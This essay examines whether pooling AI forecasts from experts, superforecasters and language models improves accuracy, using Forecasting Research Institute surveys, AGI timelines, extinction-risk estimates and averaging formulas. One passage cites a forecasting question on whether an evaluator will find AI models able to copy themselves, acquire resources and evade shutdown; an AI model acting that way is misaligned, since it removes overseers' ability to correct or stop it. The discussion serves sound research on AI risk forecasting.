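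The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey about AI in science and medicine, had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Pooling the experts and superforecasters would give the superforecasters 17% of the weight if each person counted equally, and 50% if each group did.

The expert group consisted of 97 think-tank researchers who work on policy, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. The economists and policy researchers, who made up 57% of the group, are domain experts on how AI might affect jobs or regulation, but most of them would be informed outsiders on a question about a programming benchmark. Comparing the whole group with superforecasters on such a question could understate what specialists know. A fairer test would use only the computer scientists and industry professionals.

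*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the fourth wave, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked how the growing use of AI would affect AI research and what this would mean for leading technology companies. The institute chose these questions because some experts believe that AI will speed up the development of better AI so much that its capabilities explode.

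In 2022, the experts underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters expected slower progress than the experts did on all four AI questions. If the experts underestimate progress again, adding superforecasters to the pool will help only if the superforecasters expect faster progress than the experts do.

The order has reversed on when AI will match the best human forecasters on a forecasting benchmark. When the institute asked this in the fifth wave, superforecasters were the most optimistic group about AI, with a median of 2028. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in how soon machines replace superforecasters. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes the word "bullish" for their answers and argues that the full report is more nuanced than the institute's post.

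By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. This doesn't show that the models are better, so it doesn't settle when AI will pull ahead, but it does suggest that the groups with later dates were less accurate. Superforecasters are the specialists on this subject because they know better than computer scientists or economists what good forecasting involves. As with the four benchmarks in 2022, the people who knew the task best expected AI to master it soonest, and including the other groups would have made the forecast later.

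The panel's monthly design will let researchers compare repeated answers from the same groups, which the 2022 tournament could not offer until years afterwards. They can see which group corrects its forecasts faster after a surprise, and whether a pool that was too cautious one year is still too cautious the next. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave the first updated answers to a question from the original wave in summer 2025.

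## Whether the conditions for a useful mixed pool hold for AI

Most of the questions that governments and funders ask about AI have no answers yet, so nobody can score a pool of experts and superforecasters on them. An organiser can still check whether pooling could work. Pooling needs two groups that know different things and give different forecasts, errors that aren't all in the same direction, and some record showing how far to trust each group.

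### What each group knows

Staff at AI companies most clearly have private knowledge, because they see how unreleased models perform, which superforecasters can't look up. But a pool can't gain from this knowledge unless they join the panel, and only about a fifth of the experts in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's second wave came from industry. The economists and policy researchers who outnumbered them mostly depend on published results, as superforecasters do.

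The heads of AI companies warn that superintelligence is imminent, but *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of this. The leaders may be reacting to results that the panel hasn't seen. They also raise money from investors, who will probably pay more for a company that expects to build superintelligence soon. An organiser could try to separate these explanations by asking company staff for forecasts that resolve within months, such as the best score any model will reach on a particular test. If private results help, the staff should beat outsiders on those questions. But confidentiality agreements may stop the best-informed people from answering.

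Researchers who study the dangers of AI have a different stake. Many chose the field because they thought the risk was serious, and their funding depends on other people thinking so too. A comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes figures showing that about 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many effective altruists treat AI risk as a priority. Another commenter points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspects that experts willing to spend months arguing about human extinction are unusually open to unorthodox beliefs, though nobody tested this.

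Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, leaves both explanations open in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The superforecasters may know too little about the subject, or the experts may be biased towards high estimates of risk.

It is less clear what superforecasters know about AI that the experts don't. They can supply base rates, such as how long earlier technologies took to spread, but general-purpose AI has few close precedents. To judge recent progress, they read the same benchmark results as everyone else. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by five types of experts, concludes that there are only different groups "with different weaknesses", and that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years. We would expect this if they were all reacting to the same public news, and groups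 that rely on the same news tend to make similar errors.

### Forecasts that nearly coincide

By the panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the two groups' forecasts had become close. For one question, panelists estimated the chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and the year they expect this agreement if it happens. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

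Two other questions used the 80% time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It is the time a human expert needs for software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time.

| Question | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Range of outcomes for which the average beats both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | 18 months wide |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 minutes wide |
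| Year a model reaches an 8-hour horizon | 2030 | 2028 | 1 year wide |

The last column follows from the rule for bracketing, under which the average beats both estimates only if the truth falls in the middle half of the gap between them. With medians of 2047 and 2050, the truth would have to fall between late 2047 and early 2049.

For any other date, averaging changes little. If AGI arrives in 2035, the experts will have missed by 15 years, the superforecasters by 12 and the average by 13.5. Pooling the groups would avoid relying on the worse one, but the difference is small compared with the error they share. It is also small compared with the uncertainty of the median expert, who gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming that it arrives before 2100.

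The time-horizon forecasts may already show an error shared by both groups. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The record needed to rise only another 24 minutes to reach the higher of the two groups' medians, with more than seven months of the year left. If it doubled only once a year from 8 May, it would pass eight hours around September 2027, before either group's median year. Averaging the superforecasters' 2028 with the experts' 2030 would then make the superforecasters' forecast worse.

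These figures also show superforecasters expecting slightly faster AI progress than the experts on all three questions, whereas in 2022 they expected slower progress. The institute asked twice, nine months apart, how large AI's impact will be by 2040, and the answers show part of this change. Respondents used Nate Silver's ten-point scale, which puts credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them, from 0.36 to 0.17. If both groups were too low before, each has become more accurate, but a pool of their forecasts has less disagreement to average out.

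Experts disagree with one another even though the two groups' medians are similar. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. An organiser can therefore get much of the benefit of averaging from experts alone, and adding superforecasters on these questions would mainly make the panel larger.

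The two groups also gave the same median probability, 80%, that the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. Averaging their forecasts leaves the probability at 80%, but extremizing could raise it. If both groups had started from even odds and reached 80% using independent evidence, the combined forecast should be about 94%. But the groups share so much evidence that there is little reason to move the forecast that far.

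The wording also creates a problem, because panelists are partly predicting their own future opinions. If some people forecast the technology and others forecast the vote, their average is not a forecast of either. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* found an error involving this kind of framing in an earlier question, and the institute revised its report.

### No record from which to set weights

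When two groups disagree, an organiser would like to give more weight to the one that has been right more often. The 2022 tournament made it possible to try this for long-range risks, because the same people forecast both near-term events and human extinction. If the accurate forecasters had all given low estimates of extinction risk, a funder would have had some reason to prefer those estimates.

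The Forecasting Research Institute compared people's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. An organiser therefore can't yet use near-term accuracy to weight long-range forecasts. But 38 questions are too few to rule out a modest relationship. Many also concerned quantities that change slowly, and skill at predicting those may have little to do with judging a new technology.

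More questions will resolve in 2030, but some can provide strong evidence in only one direction. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the actual outcome nine times the probability the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given it only 1.09 times the probability the experts did.

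Karger and his colleagues looked for better questions in a separate project with 22 people. A group worried about AI put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, while a sceptical group put it at about 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and largely understood each other's arguments. The researchers asked them how their estimates would change if various events did or didn't happen by 2030. Learning the answer to the most informative question would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

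For example, one question is whether a body such as METR will conclude that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being shut down. The sceptics said that such a conclusion would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance. For their answers to be consistent, the opposite result, which they expect, should lower their estimate only to about 0.09%.

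The tournament had participants predict each other's forecasts as a substitute for a long track record. Those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction, so weighting forecasts by this skill would favour the superforecasters' side. But a participant can be good at predicting what others think without knowing whether they are right.

A commenter on the announcement counters that several forecasters with very strong results elsewhere, including the group Samotsvety and Peter Wildeford, give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admits that this is a small and possibly biased selection. Still, an organiser who follows the best forecasters can get different answers depending on whose record they use.

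### An eightfold gap on extinction

The panel's AGI medians differ by three years, but in the 2022 tournament the median expert gave a 3% chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. (The 6% and 1% given for AI in Karger's interview match the tournament's medians for extinction from any cause.) Both groups barely changed their estimates over four months of debate.

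The formula for combining two such numbers makes a noticeable difference:

| Method | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the probabilities | 1.7% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.1% |

The geometric mean multiplies the two groups' odds and takes the square root. The experts' odds are 0.0309 and the superforecasters' are 0.0038, so the combined odds are 0.0109, or a probability of 1.1%. The experts' estimate is about 2.8 times this figure, which is itself about 2.8 times the superforecasters' estimate. The arithmetic mean is proportionally much closer to the experts' estimate. It is a little over half of theirs and more than four times the superforecasters'. Even if the superforecasters had said 0.001%, the arithmetic mean would still be 1.5%.

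The right formula depends on why the groups disagree. Someone who thinks one group is right but can't tell which should use the arithmetic mean, because giving 3% and 0.38% a 50% chance each of being right makes the overall probability 1.7%. The geometric mean makes more sense if both groups are judging the same evidence with random error, and are as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. Extremizing would be a bad idea either way, because squaring the combined odds of 0.0109 gives a probability of 0.012%, about a thirtieth of the superforecasters' 0.38%.

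No future event could show which average was better calibrated. Both gave humanity a more than 98% chance of surviving to 2100, so survival would be little evidence for one over the other, and if humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts.

The answer format may matter more than the formula. In the institute's survey of the public, asking for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages lowered estimates by six orders of magnitude. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in the tournament, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be huge. If percentages made both groups' answers ten times too high, that error would be larger than the gap between the groups, and no average of their answers would remove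 it.

A funder therefore has to decide whether to publish one number or two. The case for one is that whoever makes the decision needs a single estimate. Suppose a safety programme is worth its cost only if the risk is above 1%. The experts' estimate is above that threshold and the superforecasters' is below it, so somebody has to combine them. If the organiser doesn't do this openly, with a stated formula, an official will do it privately, perhaps by choosing whichever group's estimate is more convenient.

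The case for reporting two numbers is that the average hides the disagreement between the groups. A report that gives only 1.1% suggests that informed people think the risk is about 1%, but the typical member of each group disagrees with that figure. It also leaves out that the funding decision depends on which group to believe. Karger wants published estimates to include both views, so that people in policy debates can say where they start and why they disagree.

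A single forecast for 2100 can also make people who disagree about timing seem to disagree about whether the danger is real. In the 22-person project, both sides gave about a 90% chance that AI will exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance that one of a broader set of AI disasters would happen within the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Two people whose risk estimates for this century differ by a factor of 250 might still support many of the same precautions.

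When the gap is this large, it seems better to publish both medians. If a decision needs a single figure, a pooled one can appear beside them with its formula. For the AGI dates, giving only a single number would lose almost no information.

### Machine forecasts as a third source

If experts and superforecasters now give similar forecasts about AI, an organiser might get more variety from language models, which are now accurate enough to consider. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported probable parity between AI and superforecasters on ForecastBench. At that time, a system from the company Cassi AI was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms.

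But the superforecasters in that comparison last made forecasts in 2024, on different questions, and the institute used a statistical adjustment to account for the difference. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human figure stays fixed. The institute acknowledged the problem and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Metaculus avoids it by giving people and AI systems the same new questions. It compares a team of the ten best AI forecasters with a team of ten of its professional forecasters, using a score that is zero when the teams do equally well and negative when the people do better. The score was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the next score at −0.26, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Professionals still took the top four individual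 places. In a separate public contest, however, AI systems finished first, second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

When people and machines are nearly equally accurate, a pool of the two should do well unless their errors are almost identical. The spring results suggest that they aren't. Metaculus found that the professionals scored better on 64% of the 99 questions, but that many of the AI team's wins were by larger margins. The AI team was ahead on questions about quantities and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though the samples were small. Metaculus did not score a combined team.

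*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) scored a pool of language-model forecasts and existing forecasts on 4,974 resolved yes-or-no questions. Most of the existing forecasts came from prediction markets and forecasting crowds, and about a tenth came from statistical models. Four language models forecast the same questions without seeing the existing forecasts or searching for news. The best model had a Brier score 25% worse than the existing forecasts after recalibration, but the pool scored 3.35% better than the existing forecasts.

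Tiwari and colleagues explain this by looking at what happens when the model disagrees with the crowd. Let *d* be the model's probability minus the crowd's, and *e* the crowd's probability minus the outcome. The best fraction of the way to move from the crowd towards the model is

−(average of *d* × *e*) / (average of *d*²)

and the resulting fall in the Brier score is the square of the average of *d* × *e*, divided by the average of *d*². Suppose that the two typically differ by 20 percentage points, so the average of *d*² is 0.04, and that the average of *d* × *e* is −0.008. The organiser should move a fifth of the way towards the model, which lowers the Brier score by 0.0016. The model can be less accurate than the crowd and still help, as long as the crowd tends to be too high when the model is lower and too low when it is higher.

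How much a mixed pool gains depends on its weights. If Tiwari and colleagues had combined the crowd with only the best model, their 3.35% gain would imply an error correlation of about 0.78 and an ideal weight of about a quarter for the model. An equal average would then have gained only about 0.3%. This calculation is rough because they used four models and different weights for different sources. They also learned those weights from past questions, and a panel forecasting AGI has no past questions to learn from.

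Two features of the study limit how far it applies to current systems. The forecasts were retrospective, and the researchers can't prove that no answers leaked into the models' training data, although each model's data ended at least 31 days before the forecast date. The models were also fairly weak and had no access to news. A stronger system that reads what the crowd reads might be more accurate but add less new information. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger but redundant one. Adding several leading models may not help much either, because research described in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) found that their forecasts can be highly correlated.

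Simple averaging sometimes fails. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared people's and language models' predictions about new ventures. Combining the best person with the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than Gemini's alone. An ensemble of all the people and models also did worse than Gemini. But Gemini was known to be the best of the 20 models only after the results were in, and an organiser would have had to choose it beforehand. Metaculus saw similar dilution among AI forecasters in summer 2026, when a team of all 274 scored −12.08 against the professionals.

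An organiser who wants a third source also has to keep it separate from the existing forecast, because a forecast that starts from the crowd's price will contain many of the crowd's mistakes. When Tiwari and colleagues showed the existing forecast to the models, the potential Brier score gain from combining the two forecasts fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. On ForecastBench's market questions, AI systems receive the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were given, and that none reliably beat it.

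*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. Averaging a forecaster's prediction with that of the model they consulted would count some of the evidence twice. To avoid this, experts and superforecasters would need to record their forecasts before consulting a model, and the model would need to make its own before seeing theirs.

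None of these tests combined language models with a panel of AI experts, and most of the questions resolved within months. The models' record is also weaker on conditional questions, such as how much a licensing law would slow AI development if a government passed one. They did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions in an earlier test by the Forecasting Research Institute, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts still thought them worse at these than top superforecasters in November 2026. An organiser could test a language model's forecasts of next year's benchmark scores and weight them accordingly within a year or two, but a model has no more of a record than the people do on extinction by 2100.
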